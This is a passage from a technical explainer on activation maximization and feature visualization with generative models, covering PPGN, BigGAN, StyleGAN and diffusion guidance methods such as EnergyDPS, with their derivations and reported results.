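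where ε1 has absorbed the factor 1/σ². The denoiser R is a fully connected network that squeezes the 4,096 entries of a code down to 500 numbers and expands them again. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on fc6 codes with noise of about 10% of the mean activation. The results were disappointing: the chain mixed faster than PPGN-x, but the pictures resembled DGN-AM's and still lacked variety. They suspect that this denoiser had learned the distribution of codes poorly.

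Joint PPGN-h denoises the code by passing it through an image. The generator G produces an image from the code and the encoder E turns it back into a code, so E(G(z)) replaces R(z) in the update. To make this pair a proper denoising autoencoder, Nguyen and colleagues retrained G with noise on the code, the pool5 activations and the image, and added a loss for errors in the recovered code. They then sampled with the same amounts of noise. Image quality and mixing improved substantially over the earlier versions. Adding more noise made training unstable.

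The last version drops both the training noise and the extra loss, which leaves the same generator as in DGN-AM and makes this the most informative comparison of the five. The two methods use identical networks and the same tiny amount of noise, and their updates differ only by the term ε1 (E(G(z)) − z). The chain moved from one picture to quite different ones only when this term was included, and otherwise stayed where it was. The variety therefore comes from the learned prior, not from a better generator.

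This version also departs furthest from the theory. Alain and Bengio's result requires a denoiser trained with noise, but this version was trained without any. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator tolerates noisy codes: adding noise of up to 20% of the mean fc6 activation to a photograph's code did little damage to the picture. This suggests that the term pulls odd codes back towards ordinary ones, but it doesn't make the term a score. The sampling noise is also negligible, since adding 10⁻¹⁷ to an entry of size 1 changes nothing even in 64-bit arithmetic. By the formula for the distorted distribution, both exponents would exceed 10²⁹. With so little noise, a chain climbing a fixed function should settle at a peak. This one keeps moving, perhaps because E(G(z)) − z need not be the gradient of any function. Its pictures are varied and each activates the unit, but they aren't random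 draws from p(x|c), so we can learn little about the unit from how often a kind of picture appears.

If a code represents something that G fails to generate, the encoder won't find it in the image, and the prior term moves the code towards what G did generate. Codes that the encoder can recover from G's image stay nearly unchanged. The prior thus favours images that the generator and encoder can reproduce, whichever unit is being studied, and it hinders activation maximization for a unit that responds most strongly to something G generates badly.

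### Choosing the step sizes and losses

To choose the prior's weight, ε1, Nguyen and colleagues started from the code of a real photograph, targeted the "planetarium" class and varied ε1 with the other settings fixed. At zero, the chain did not mix. At small values, it moved from one planetarium to another. At large values, the prior outweighed the class gradient, and the chain drifted through generic pictures that no longer showed planetariums. They set ε1 to 10⁻⁵ because this gave the best quality and variety for many classes. Although ε2 is 100,000 times as large as ε1, the vectors they multiply can differ greatly in length, so the unit's gradient does not necessarily contribute 100,000 times as much to each step.

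The upper end of this range can mislead someone who wants to understand a unit, because images there can look perfectly natural while the unit has almost no influence on them. Nguyen and colleagues chose ε1 by how the images looked, so the activation needs to be checked separately. Adding more sampling noise did not make up for a poorly chosen ε1, since it often made the images worse without reliably speeding up mixing.

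The choice of generator losses also departs from the theory. The fc6 loss trains E(G(z)) to return z, yet matching pool5 alone gave better images than matching fc6 alone or both layers. Nguyen and colleagues compared the losses by feeding the codes of real photographs to G, without any search, so the comparison measures the quality of G's images and not how well E(G(z)) − z works as a prior.

### Measured quality and variety

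The supplement to the PPGN paper compares Noiseless Joint PPGN-h with photographs and with AC-GAN, a class-conditional GAN that had produced the largest ImageNet images until then. Inception accuracy is the share of pictures that Google's Inception classifier assigns to the intended class. The Inception score is higher when each picture clearly belongs to one class and the whole set covers many classes. MS-SSIM measures how similar pictures of the same class are, so a lower value means more variety. The last column counts the classes whose pictures vary more than those of ImageNet's least varied class.

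| Images | Size | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 of 1,000 |

The accuracy is impressive for its time. It also shows that PPGN's images aren't merely patterns that exploit the guiding classifier's weaknesses, because Inception took no part in the search. Nguyen and colleagues call PPGN and AC-GAN similar in variety, with 829 classes for PPGN and 847 for AC-GAN. At equal image size, PPGN's figure drops to 770 while AC-GAN's stays at 847, which favours AC-GAN, although the paper describes the resizing as imperfect. Photographs did better than PPGN on every measure.

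The table has no row for DGN-AM, so the evidence for the central claim, that PPGN fixes the lack of variety in DGN-AM's images, is visual. The images do support the claim. For the "volcano" class, Nguyen and colleagues ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97 and displayed 400 of the rest. These show dormant and glowing volcanoes with one or two peaks, above scree, forest or glaciers, under skies from midday blue to black.

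An investigator can learn more from such a set than from 400 versions of one picture. If pictures with a black sky also activate the unit strongly, the unit does not require a blue one. A feature's presence in every picture is weaker evidence that the unit requires it, so a green slope in all of them would raise the same doubt as the lawn mower's grass.

Later generators have scored much higher. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) reports an Inception score of 186.7 for a diffusion model at the same image size. Stronger classifier guidance raised the score to 283.9, well above the 210.4 that Nguyen and colleagues measured for photographs, but the model then covered less of the variety in the data. A high score evidently reflects how recognizable the images are to a classifier more than how closely they match real ones.

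### A hidden unit that responds to faces

Hidden units have no class probability, so Nguyen and colleagues used a softmax across all channels at one position of the layer, which turns the channels' activations into shares that add up to 1. They applied it to unit 196 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which CaffeNet closely follows. Earlier work had identified this unit as a face detector. They again ran ten chains of 200 steps, kept only pictures that gave the unit a share of at least 0.97, and displayed 400 of them.

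Many of the pictures showed human faces, from different angles and with or without hats. Others showed dog faces or masks. A few had no face, such as houses whose windows resemble eye sockets and a picture with something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. Because of the threshold, each picture activated unit 196 much more than any other channel at that position, so the generator alone doesn't explain the houses. "Face detector" is therefore too narrow a description if it means that the unit responds only to faces.

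We can't tell from the pictures what the unit detects in a house. Dark spots on a paler surface may be enough, but the pictures also contain walls and roofs, and only altered versions could separate the effects of these features. The mix of faces also doesn't show which faces the unit responds to most strongly, because the generator was trained on far more of some kinds than others. More than a hundred ImageNet categories are dog breeds, while people have no category of their own. The house, which was unexpected, is the most useful result. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such findings can help predict where a network will fail, and this one is easy to test by showing the unit photographs of houses with two dark windows.

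They did the same for that layer's unit 243, which earlier work had described as a text detector, and again produced more varied pictures than previous methods had.

### Captions and the return of fooling images

The name "plug and play" means that either factor of the product can be replaced without retraining the other. With a classifier trained on places, the ImageNet generator produced images of alleys and hotel rooms. Nguyen and colleagues could also impose another constraint by adding its gradient. To fill a 100 × 100 pixel hole in a photograph, they penalized differences between the generated image and the photograph around the hole, while the class term guided the generator toward a suitable object.

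Generating images from captions was harder than generating them from classes. The method replaced the classifier with a captioning network, which writes a description of an image, and searched for images to which that network would give a chosen description. It could distinguish a red car from a blue one, and oranges from a pile of oranges. Image quality was lower than for classes, and images of people and giraffes often failed. Some results were fooling images, which a person could not recognize even though the captioning network scored the chosen caption as a very good fit.

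Nguyen and colleagues offer three plausible explanations: a caption of 10 to 15 words may produce conflicting gradients, the captioning network is easy to fool, and gradients may deteriorate as they pass through so many layers. The main lesson under any of them is that a learned prior makes fooling images rarer but does not rule them out. The prior is one soft constraint in a sum, so a strong enough gradient from the other network can outweigh it. This generator can also produce many images that do not look like photographs.

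A strange picture can still accurately reflect what the network has learned. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a DGN-AM search for the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" that produced branches and trees with no birds. The generator might have been bad at drawing birds, so they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird. The captioning network still reported one. It had apparently learned to expect birds wherever there are branches.

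### The same sum in diffusion models

Diffusion models revived the PPGN update on a much larger scale. Dividing their noise estimate by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives the score at time-step t, much as subtracting x from a denoised image does in PPGN. To steer the model towards a class, Dhariwal and Nichol add a classifier's gradient:

∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + s · ∂log p(c|x_t)/∂x_t

The scale s plays the same role as the ratio between ε2 and ε1. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, presents the same decomposition and notes that the added gradient reduces variety. The added gradient also brings back the danger of adversarial images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) observes that following a classifier's gradient while generating an image can be seen as an adversarial attack on that classifier.

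The biggest change is in the prior. PPGN's denoiser does not account for the noise level, while the network in a diffusion model receives it as an input and learns the score at every level. Song and Ermon proposed this to fix the faults they had identified. Heavy noise fills the empty regions between clusters, so the score is reliable there and the chain can cross them. The sampler then lowers the noise in stages until the image is almost clean. In the two-cluster test, this recovered the correct proportions.

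The change makes the classifier term less reliable. PPGN's classifier always receives a finished picture G(z), but a diffusion model produces noisy intermediate images, on which an ordinary classifier performs badly. Go, Lee and colleagues (2022), who also use "plug-and-play" to mean the freedom to exchange networks, found in *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models* that a standard ResNet-50 gave no useful guidance on such images. Even with later remedies, estimates of the guiding gradient remain noisy, according to *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026).

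Zhou and colleagues return to the study of units, using the same kind of product. They sample from the tilted distribution, which is proportional to p(x) · exp(β a(x)), where β sets how strongly the activation a(x) counts. If a(x) is the log probability of a class, the second factor becomes p(c|x)^β, and setting β = 1 gives the product PPGN started from. Using the raw activation instead avoids the softmax, so a picture no longer scores higher for suppressing other units.

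## What different generators can and cannot draw

Since a search through a generator stays within that generator's range,

max over codes z of a(G(z)) ≤ max over images x of a(x)

The two sides are equal only if the generator's range contains an image that excites the unit as strongly as any image could. When it doesn't, the search still returns the best image it found, with no sign that a stronger one exists, and that image may look flawless.

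Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found that such gaps can be complete. They used a network that assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and compared the objects in generated and real images. A GAN trained on photographs of churches drew too few people, cars and fences. They then took photographs containing these objects and looked for the closest images the generator could draw. Searching over codes worked poorly for such a deep generator, so they searched over the activations of an intermediate layer. The later layers can draw everything the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce a fence, neither can the generator. The reconstructions showed convincing churches but left these objects out entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them. The search may have missed better matches, but visualizing a fence-detecting unit through this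 generator might well produce a convincing church with no fence.

### Realism and flexibility in DeePSim and BigGAN

DeePSim, the feature-inverting generator of DGN-AM, takes a code of 4,096 numbers and tends to draw textures. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet photographs and their class labels, draws photorealistic objects from only 256 numbers. Half of these are the class embedding, a vector learned during training for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other 128 are random noise, which controls pose, size and viewpoint. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the original BigGAN generator splits the noise vector into chunks, joins each chunk to the class embedding and feeds each result to a different block of layers, so the class influences every stage of the drawing.

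Wang and Ponce compared the two generators before using them on neurons. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that an Inception classifier computes for them. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these features, with subscripts g for generated images and r for real ones, then

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½)

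where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance is zero when the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Wang and Ponce used 50,000 images from each generator, and included noise and two other photograph collections, THINGS and COCO, for scale.

| Images compared with ImageNet | FID |
|---|---|
| BigGAN, trained class embeddings | 10 |
| THINGS photographs | 21.8 |
| COCO photographs | 43.6 |
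| BigGAN, random class vectors | 44 |
| DeePSim | 197 |
| Pink noise | 380 |
| White noise | 416 |

The usual comparison of distance from ImageNet is 197 for DeePSim against 10 for BigGAN, but 44 is probably the better figure for BigGAN because activation maximization can use embeddings other than the 1,000 trained ones. Even at 44, BigGAN's images are about as close to ImageNet as COCO's real photographs are. The 197 may somewhat overstate DeePSim's distance, because Wang and Ponce drew its codes from a Gaussian, which yields many negative entries, while the fc6 codes it learned to invert have none. Still, an object detector found objects far less often in DeePSim's images than in BigGAN's, which scored much like ImageNet photographs.

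The ranking reversed when they tested flexibility. They took 101 random photographs from another collection, EcoSet, and adjusted each generator's code for 401 steps to reduce the squared pixel error. The median pixel correlation between photograph and reconstruction was 0.89 for DeePSim and 0.60 for BigGAN. BigGAN often matched the overall colours but put a single humanlike object in the middle, whatever the photograph showed.

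Both results are consistent with a trade-off between realism and expressiveness. Almost any code near the ones BigGAN usually receives produces a plausible object, so a search needs few extra constraints to keep its images realistic, but it can't easily produce an edge or a patch of texture alone. DeePSim can draw even scrambled or colour-inverted photographs, but its realism depends on constraints such as DGN-AM's clipping. Two generators are too few to show that this trade-off holds in general, especially as these two also differ in architecture, training and code length.

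### Why equal steps in a code change the image unequally

A generator also determines which images a search reaches easily. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, define the distance between two codes as the distance between the images they produce. For a small step δ away from a code z, the squared distance is approximately

d²(z, z + δ) ≈ δᵀ H(z) δ

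The matrix H(z) is the metric that the generator induces on its codes. With pixel distance, H = JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives ∂G(z)/∂z from the DGN-AM update. Wang and Ponce mostly used LPIPS, a distance based on the activations of a trained network that roughly follows human judgements of similarity. Pixel distance gave nearly the same metric up to a scale factor.

The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in the code, and each eigenvalue λ measures how fast the image changes along its direction. A short step of length s changes the image by about s√λ. Suppose a generator's code has two entries, and a unit step in the first changes the image by 10 while a unit step in the second changes it by 0.1. The eigenvalues are 100 and 0.01. A step in the second entry must be 100 times as long as a step in the first to change the image equally.

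Plain gradient ascent does the reverse. The gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ times the pixel gradient. If both image changes would raise the activation equally, the gradient is 10 for the first entry and 0.1 for the second. Multiplying by J again gives image changes of 100 and 0.01, each times the step size, so the search makes the first change 10,000 times as large as the second. Even within the generator's range, then, a picture from a short search partly reflects which image changes need only a small change in the code.

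Real generators are at least this uneven. Wang and Ponce found that the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude in the generators they examined. The last column below shows how many directions account for 99% of the sum of all eigenvalues.

| Generator and code | Numbers in the code | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| DeePSim (fc6) | 4,096 | 297 |
| BigGAN, whole code | 256 | 10 |
| BigGAN, class part | 128 | 8 |
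| BigGAN, noise part | 128 | 29 |

In the noise part of BigGAN's input, the strongest directions turned an animal's head or changed its size and distance, while weaker ones altered the background and shading. A short gradient search could therefore turn a dog around long before changing the grass behind it. When 185 people looked at images from four GANs, about 94% noticed a change along the ten strongest directions but only 49% along the ten weakest, even though the steps along the weakest were 5 to 10 times as long.

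This unevenness is easy to miss because a random direction mixes strong and weak ones, so it changes the image at a moderate rate. The unevenness seems to come from training. In a trained BigGAN, successive layers amplify the same directions. Shuffling the weights removes this agreement and makes the eigenvalues more equal. Wang and Ponce also suggest that real images may mostly vary in a few ways, noting that GANs trained on faces have similar strong directions, such as head angle, age and gender.

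The strong directions are largely the same throughout a given code space, so a researcher can compute an average metric once and use it to set the steps. This helps most when no gradient is available and the search has to try many codes and keep the better ones, as with real neurons. For units of AlexNet, restricting such a search to 500 of DeePSim's 4,096 dimensions did not lower the activations it reached. In BigGAN, scaling the steps by the metric raised the activations. The step size also has to suit the generator. Wang and Ponce later used the same search algorithm for both generators, but set the initial step to 3.0 for DeePSim and to between 0.06 and 0.12 for BigGAN.

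The geometry also complicates the inversion test. In the 2021 experiments, Wang and Ponce used a more elaborate search to recover images that BigGAN itself had drawn, for which a perfect code must exist. The average remaining LPIPS distance was 0.195, no better than the 0.189 for ImageNet photographs. Rotating the code to line up with the metric's eigenvectors reduced the distances to 0.144 for BigGAN's own images and 0.162 for the photographs. Much of the error for photographs may therefore come from the search failing to find good codes rather than from the limits of BigGAN's range. Either problem would prevent activation maximization from producing an image.

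*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) offers a different remedy. It trains a variational autoencoder in which chosen units control particular dimensions of the code. The search then changes only those dimensions, with a penalty for moving to codes that are unlikely under the prior. This search changed activations more reliably than one through a standard autoencoder and kept the images closer to their starting points.

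### Optimizing BigGAN's class embedding

A class-conditional GAN allows a search over the class vector alone. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, solve

maximize the average over noise z of log p(y | G(c, z)) over class vectors c

where p(y | G(c, z)) is a classifier's probability for the target class y. Each step draws images for a batch of 20 noise vectors, averages their log probabilities and sends the gradient back through the classifier and BigGAN to c. The noise vectors change every 20 steps, and a run takes 200 steps. Clipping keeps each entry of c between −0.59 and 0.61. The result is a vector that should activate the class output under many different noise vectors, so, like PPGN's varied samples, its images can reveal which poses the unit does not require.

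Ordinary samples can make a generator's range look smaller than it is. Li and colleagues found an example while trying to repair BigGAN. With its trained embedding for the "window screen" class, BigGAN produced unrecognizable patterns. A search that started near the mean of all the class embeddings found a vector that produced varied, recognizable screens, and the share that Inception labelled correctly rose from 56% to 70%. BigGAN had been able to draw window screens all along, but needed a different embedding to do so.

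They also searched for 50 kinds of scene from Places365, a collection of place photographs. For "hotel room", which is not an ImageNet class, BigGAN drew bedrooms with lamps and windows, while the closest ImageNet class, "quilt", mostly gave beds and blankets. A places classifier recognized 49% of the optimized images, compared with 17% for the closest ImageNet classes and 57% for real photographs. The same kind of classifier had guided the search, which probably inflates the 49%. However, the FID also improved, from 53 to 41.

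Changing the class vector can't restore an ability the generator has lost. When Li and colleagues kept training a smaller BigGAN until it began to fail, its "parachute" images turned into empty blue sky. Optimizing the class vector still brought back some parachutes, but overall quality and variety fell as training went on.

In one preliminary test, they guided the search with AlexNet, Inception, a standard ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained to withstand noise, and saw no substantial differences in the images. The four classifiers may respond to similar features, or BigGAN may produce much the same objects whichever network guides it. In either case, comparing the images would reveal little about how the networks differ.

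### StyleGAN and searches among faces

StyleGAN is a family of GANs often trained on a single subject, such as faces or cats. The design does not require a narrow subject, and *Brain2GAN* uses one version trained on faces and another trained on ImageNet. A small network turns a Gaussian code z of 512 numbers into a second code w of the same length, which adjusts the features in each layer of the image generator. Most searches use w. For a StyleGAN2 trained on faces at 256 pixels, Wang and Ponce found that 99% of the eigenvalue sum lay in 13 directions of z but in 157 directions of w, so equal steps in w change the image more evenly.

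Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, applied StyleGAN2 to an ImageNet classifier that they had retrained to recognize 40 attributes of celebrity faces. For a chosen channel they solve

maximize a(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖² over codes w

where a is the channel's average activation and ŵ is the mean of the w codes. The search starts at ŵ, which draws a typical face, and λ controls how far it may move away. Small values of λ gave believable people with exaggerated features, like caricatures. This makes subtle differences between units easier to see than in a general-purpose generator. A channel that prefers an unusual jaw, for instance, gets a complete face with that jaw.

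Visualizing the same channels without a generator often produced images that shared distinctive features with the generated ones, as if both showed the same imaginary person. This is good evidence that those features come from the channel. Some other features, such as the person's gender, appeared in run after run but turned out to be artifacts of the optimization. Repeating a search can't establish that a feature matters to the channel, because every run starts from the same mean face and uses the same generator.

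Another test reversed the signs of more and more of one channel's largest weights, until the search could no longer move away from the mean face. The resulting image was a realistic face, but the channel had no influence on it. A search for a unit that detects wheels would also produce a face unrelated to the unit, since every image in this generator's usual range is a face. A face-trained StyleGAN can show which faces activate a unit most, but not whether faces activate it more than other images do.

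Attacks that try to reconstruct people from a face-recognition network use nearly the same search, with a person's class output as the unit. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) reports that the generator must cover the same subject as the network but need not cover the same people. Its attack leaves out the GAN's discriminator, which would keep the images close to the generator's training data. But unrestricted w codes can also produce unnatural faces. In *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024), such codes gave images that the attacked network recognized with high confidence and a second face-recognition network did not. An attacker would count these images as failures, but they are real responses of the attacked network, and a tighter restraint on w would have hidden them from someone studying it.

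## Steering a diffusion model's denoising steps with a unit's gradient

In a diffusion model, a unit's gradient can steer the image at every denoising step, which researchers call guidance. A search through a GAN, by contrast, can only change the code and see what image results. Because each denoising step also adds random noise, repeated runs of the diffusion model give different images.

### Adding a gradient to a denoising step

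Suppose the sampler has reached a noisy image x_t. The network estimates the noise in it, written ε̂. Since x_t is a mixture of image and noise in known proportions, removing the estimated noise gives a prediction of the finished picture:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

This predicted clean image is poor at the early, noisy steps because, like the output of PPGN's denoiser, it is an average of many possible originals. Dividing by √ᾱ_t also magnifies errors. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in ε̂ becomes an error of about 0.1 in x̂_0. The sampler therefore moves only part of the way toward x̂_0. It draws the next, slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with a small variance Σ and a mean μ that is a weighted sum of x_t and x̂_0.

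Guidance shifts that mean. To make x_{t−1} both a plausible next image and a likely member of class c, Dhariwal and Nichol multiply the Gaussian by a classifier's probability p(c|x_{t−1}). Because the step is short, they treat log p(c|x) near μ as a straight line whose slope is the gradient g. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function moves its mean and leaves its variance alone, so the guided step is

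x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + s Σ g, Σ)

To visualize a hidden unit, an investigator uses the gradient of the activation a(x) in place of the gradient of the log probability.

The derivation sets the scale s to 1, which was too weak in practice. With an ImageNet diffusion model that received no class labels, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but Dhariwal and Nichol found on inspection that the images did not show that class. A scale of 10 raised the probability to nearly 100% and made the objects recognizable. The Fréchet inception distance from real photographs fell from 33.0 to 12.0, while recall, which measures how much of the variety in real photographs the samples cover, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. A fairly high score from the guiding network is therefore not enough to show that an image contains the intended content.

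### Networks that have seen only clean images

Unlike Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, most vision networks have not been trained on noisy images, including the standard ResNet-50 that gave Go and colleagues no useful guidance. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measured the problem by training two copies of a small classifier to detect one attribute in celebrity portraits, one on clean portraits and the other on noisy ones. As the noise increased, the clean-trained copy's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noise levels. Sampling starts at the noisiest level, so this copy would be guessing for more than three quarters of the steps it was meant to guide. Its gradient also changed much more between neighbouring noise levels of the same portrait than the noise-trained copy's did, so successive steps would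 push the image in conflicting directions.

Training the classifier on noisy images solves this for someone who wants pictures of a given class, but not for someone who wants to understand an existing network. Retraining changes the weights, and a hidden unit in the original network may have no counterpart in the new one. Noise-trained networks are also scarce. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) attributes this to the cost of training and to a lack of data in fields such as medical imaging.

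The alternative is to give the unmodified network the predicted clean image x̂_0 instead of x_t. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) takes this idea from an image-editing method called Blended Diffusion. It aims to explain a classifier's decision by changing a photograph just enough to change its class, for instance from mashed potato to guacamole. The method adds noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step process and then denoises it. At each denoising step, it adds the gradient of the target class and subtracts the gradient of a penalty for departing from the original. It uses a diffusion model trained without class labels so that the features of the new class would come from the classifier.

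The diffusion model did not prevent ordinary classifiers from producing adversarial perturbations, which people can barely see but which change the classifier's answer. When a Swin Transformer, a standard ImageNet classifier, guided the process alone, its confidence that a photograph of a ladybird showed a weevil reached 99% with hardly any visible change to the image.

Augustin and colleagues added a second classifier, trained so that small changes to the pixels don't alter its output. The gradients of such adversarially robust classifiers tend to produce changes that people can recognize. The method uses the robust classifier's gradient, but if it is more than 30° from the gradient of the classifier under study, the method first rotates it to 30°. A small step in the new direction still raises the studied classifier's confidence, and the resulting edits were clearly visible. A study with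 20 participants used a robust classifier throughout, so no rotation was needed. Participants judged 62% of the method's changes meaningful, compared with 39% for Blended Diffusion.

The rotation makes it harder to tell which classifier's features the picture shows. A direction of length 1 at 30° to the studied classifier's gradient has a component of 0.87 along that gradient and a component of 0.5 that comes only from the robust classifier. Since the studied classifier's gradient alone changed almost nothing visible, the robust classifier probably accounts for much of what a person sees. The picture is then subject to two outside influences, the generator and the robust classifier. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) point out in *DiG-IN* that the 2022 method also needs a robust classifier for each data set. They optimize the diffusion model's inputs instead of steering its steps.

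Later work has mostly kept the predicted clean image and dropped the second classifier. *GUIDE* (2024), for example, uses the predicted clean image to guide a diffusion model with a classifier trained only on clean images. In the portrait experiments of Vaeth and colleagues, this prediction restored high accuracy on noisy inputs and made the gradient much steadier, though still less steady than the noise-trained copy's. Averaging the gradient over many recent steps closed the remaining gap for the less noisy half of the process. However, a steady gradient is not sufficient, since it can point consistently towards an adversarial pattern.

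### The least unnatural way to reach a given activation

These remedies make guidance work better without saying which images it ought to produce. Zhou and colleagues propose an answer. Let p be the distribution of natural images and q the distribution of the images that an investigator gets to see. They require the mean activation under q to be at least some level m. Among all distributions that satisfy this, they choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p:

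KL(q‖p) = average over q of log(q(x)/p(x))

The divergence is zero if q and p are identical and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The solution is the tilted distribution

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(β a(x)) / Z(β)

where Z(β), the average of exp(β a(x)) over natural images, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β gives a higher mean activation, so the required level m determines β. If natural images already reach m on average, β is zero and q_β is simply p.

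The proof is short. By the definition of q_β, log(q_β(x)/p(x)) equals β a(x) − log Z(β). For any distribution q it follows that

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (mean activation under q) − log Z(β)

If q meets the requirement, its mean activation is at least m, so the last two terms sum to at least βm − log Z(β), which is the divergence of q_β from p. The first term is never negative and is zero only if q equals q_β, so every other distribution that meets the requirement has a larger divergence from p.

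A more familiar approach is to keep only the images that activate the unit above a threshold, much as researchers do when they collect a unit's top photographs. This restricts p to those images, and the restricted distribution's divergence from p is −log of the fraction of natural images that pass the threshold.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between tilting and truncation. Let each "image" be a single number x drawn from N(0, 1), let its activation be a(x) = x, and require a mean activation of 2. Tilting multiplies the density by exp(βx), which turns N(0, 1) into N(β, 1), so β must be 2 and the divergence is β²/2 = 2 nats. Truncation reaches the same mean by keeping only numbers above about 1.57. Only 5.8% of the numbers exceed this threshold, so the divergence is −log 0.058 ≈ 2.85 nats.

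| Method | Divergence from p | Share below 1.57 | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting | 2 nats | 33% | 16% |
| Truncation | 2.85 nats | 0% | 2% |

Half of the truncated numbers lie between 1.57 and 1.90, just above the threshold. The tilted distribution contains more weak examples and more very strong ones. Zhou and colleagues use a feature that responds to tennis scenes to show why this range can be useful. At lower activations, their generated images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. At the highest activations, the images always included a tennis ball, but the surroundings varied. Someone who saw only the strongest images would probably describe the feature as a ball detector.

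The theorem is correct, but its result follows partly from how the comparison is defined. The truncated distribution meets the same requirement on the mean, so its divergence cannot be lower than that of the distribution that minimizes divergence under that requirement. If an investigator needs every image to activate the unit strongly, truncation gives the smallest divergence.

Tilting also doesn't solve the lawn mower problem. The factor exp(β a(x)) depends only on the activation, so two images with equal activation keep the same relative probability they have among natural images. If nine in ten natural images with a given activation of the "lawn mower" unit contain grass, then even a perfect sampler will include grass in nine in ten of the images it generates with that activation, whether or not the unit responds to grass.

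### EnergyDPS line by line

Zhou and colleagues use EnergyDPS to draw approximate samples from the tilted distribution. It adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for reconstructing images from measurements, by rewarding a high activation instead of agreement with the measurements. It needs a trained diffusion model, a unit whose activation has a gradient, a strength β, and a step size ζ_t for each time-step, but no further training.

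1. Draw an image x_N of pure Gaussian noise, where N is the number of steps. Then carry out lines 2 to 6 for t = N, N − 1, and so on down to 1.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the score û at x_t. The score is the noise estimate in another form, −ε̂/√(1 − ᾱ_t).
3. Predict the clean image: x̂_0 = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) û) / √ᾱ_t. Substituting the score gives the same formula as before.
4. Draw fresh Gaussian noise z.
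5. Take an ordinary denoising step, x′ = w_t x_t + v_t x̂_0 + σ_t z. The weights w_t and v_t and the noise level σ_t come from the diffusion model's schedule.
6. Add the unit's gradient: x_{t−1} = x′ + ζ_t β ∂a(x̂_0)/∂x_t.

After the last pass, x_0 is the finished image.

Only line 6 differs from ordinary sampling. Its gradient is taken with respect to x_t, although the unit's network receives x̂_0, so backpropagation has to go through both networks:

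∂a(x̂_0)/∂x_t = (∂x̂_0/∂x_t)ᵀ ∂a(x̂_0)/∂x̂_0

This has the same form as the DGN-AM update, with the denoiser in place of the generator, and should suppress some of the noise in the pixel gradient for the same reason. This protection can fail, because the gradient also passed through a denoiser in the example where a ladybird became a "weevil".

The method is approximate because the unit's activation is computed for a single predicted image. Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the right correction at every noise level would draw exactly from the tilted distribution. The correction is the gradient of

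log of the average of exp(β a(x_0))

where the average runs over all the clean images x_0 that could have led to x_t. Nobody can compute this average for photographs, so EnergyDPS first averages the images into x̂_0 and then computes one activation.

In the one-dimensional example with a(x) = x, the shortcut gives exactly the right correction. But with a(x) = x² and β = 1/4, the tilted distribution is N(0, 2), and at the noisiest steps the right correction is almost twice as strong as the one EnergyDPS uses. A unit in a deep network is far from linear, so some error of this kind is likely, but nobody knows how large it is for a given unit.

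A separate network could estimate the correction, but it would have to be retrained for every unit and every β, which is impractical for thousands of features. Zhou and colleagues accept the error so that their method works with any unit. They tested the sampler on two-dimensional points drawn from four Gaussian clusters, where the exact score is known. At equal mean activation, its samples stayed closer to the original distribution than the top-scoring points or the results of regularized optimization. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how large the error becomes with photographs and a deep network.

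### A test on DINOv3 features

For a realistic test, Zhou and colleagues used a convolutional version of the vision model DINOv3. Its neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they visualized the features of a transcoder instead. A transcoder, as they use the term, is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. The layer they chose represents an image as 768 numbers at each position of a 16 × 16 grid. At every position, the transcoder computes how strongly each of its features is present, keeps the 64 largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs the 768 numbers by adding up the remaining features' directions. They trained it on a million ImageNet images until it explained 85% of the variance. Each feature is a unit here, and its activation is a map with 256 entries.

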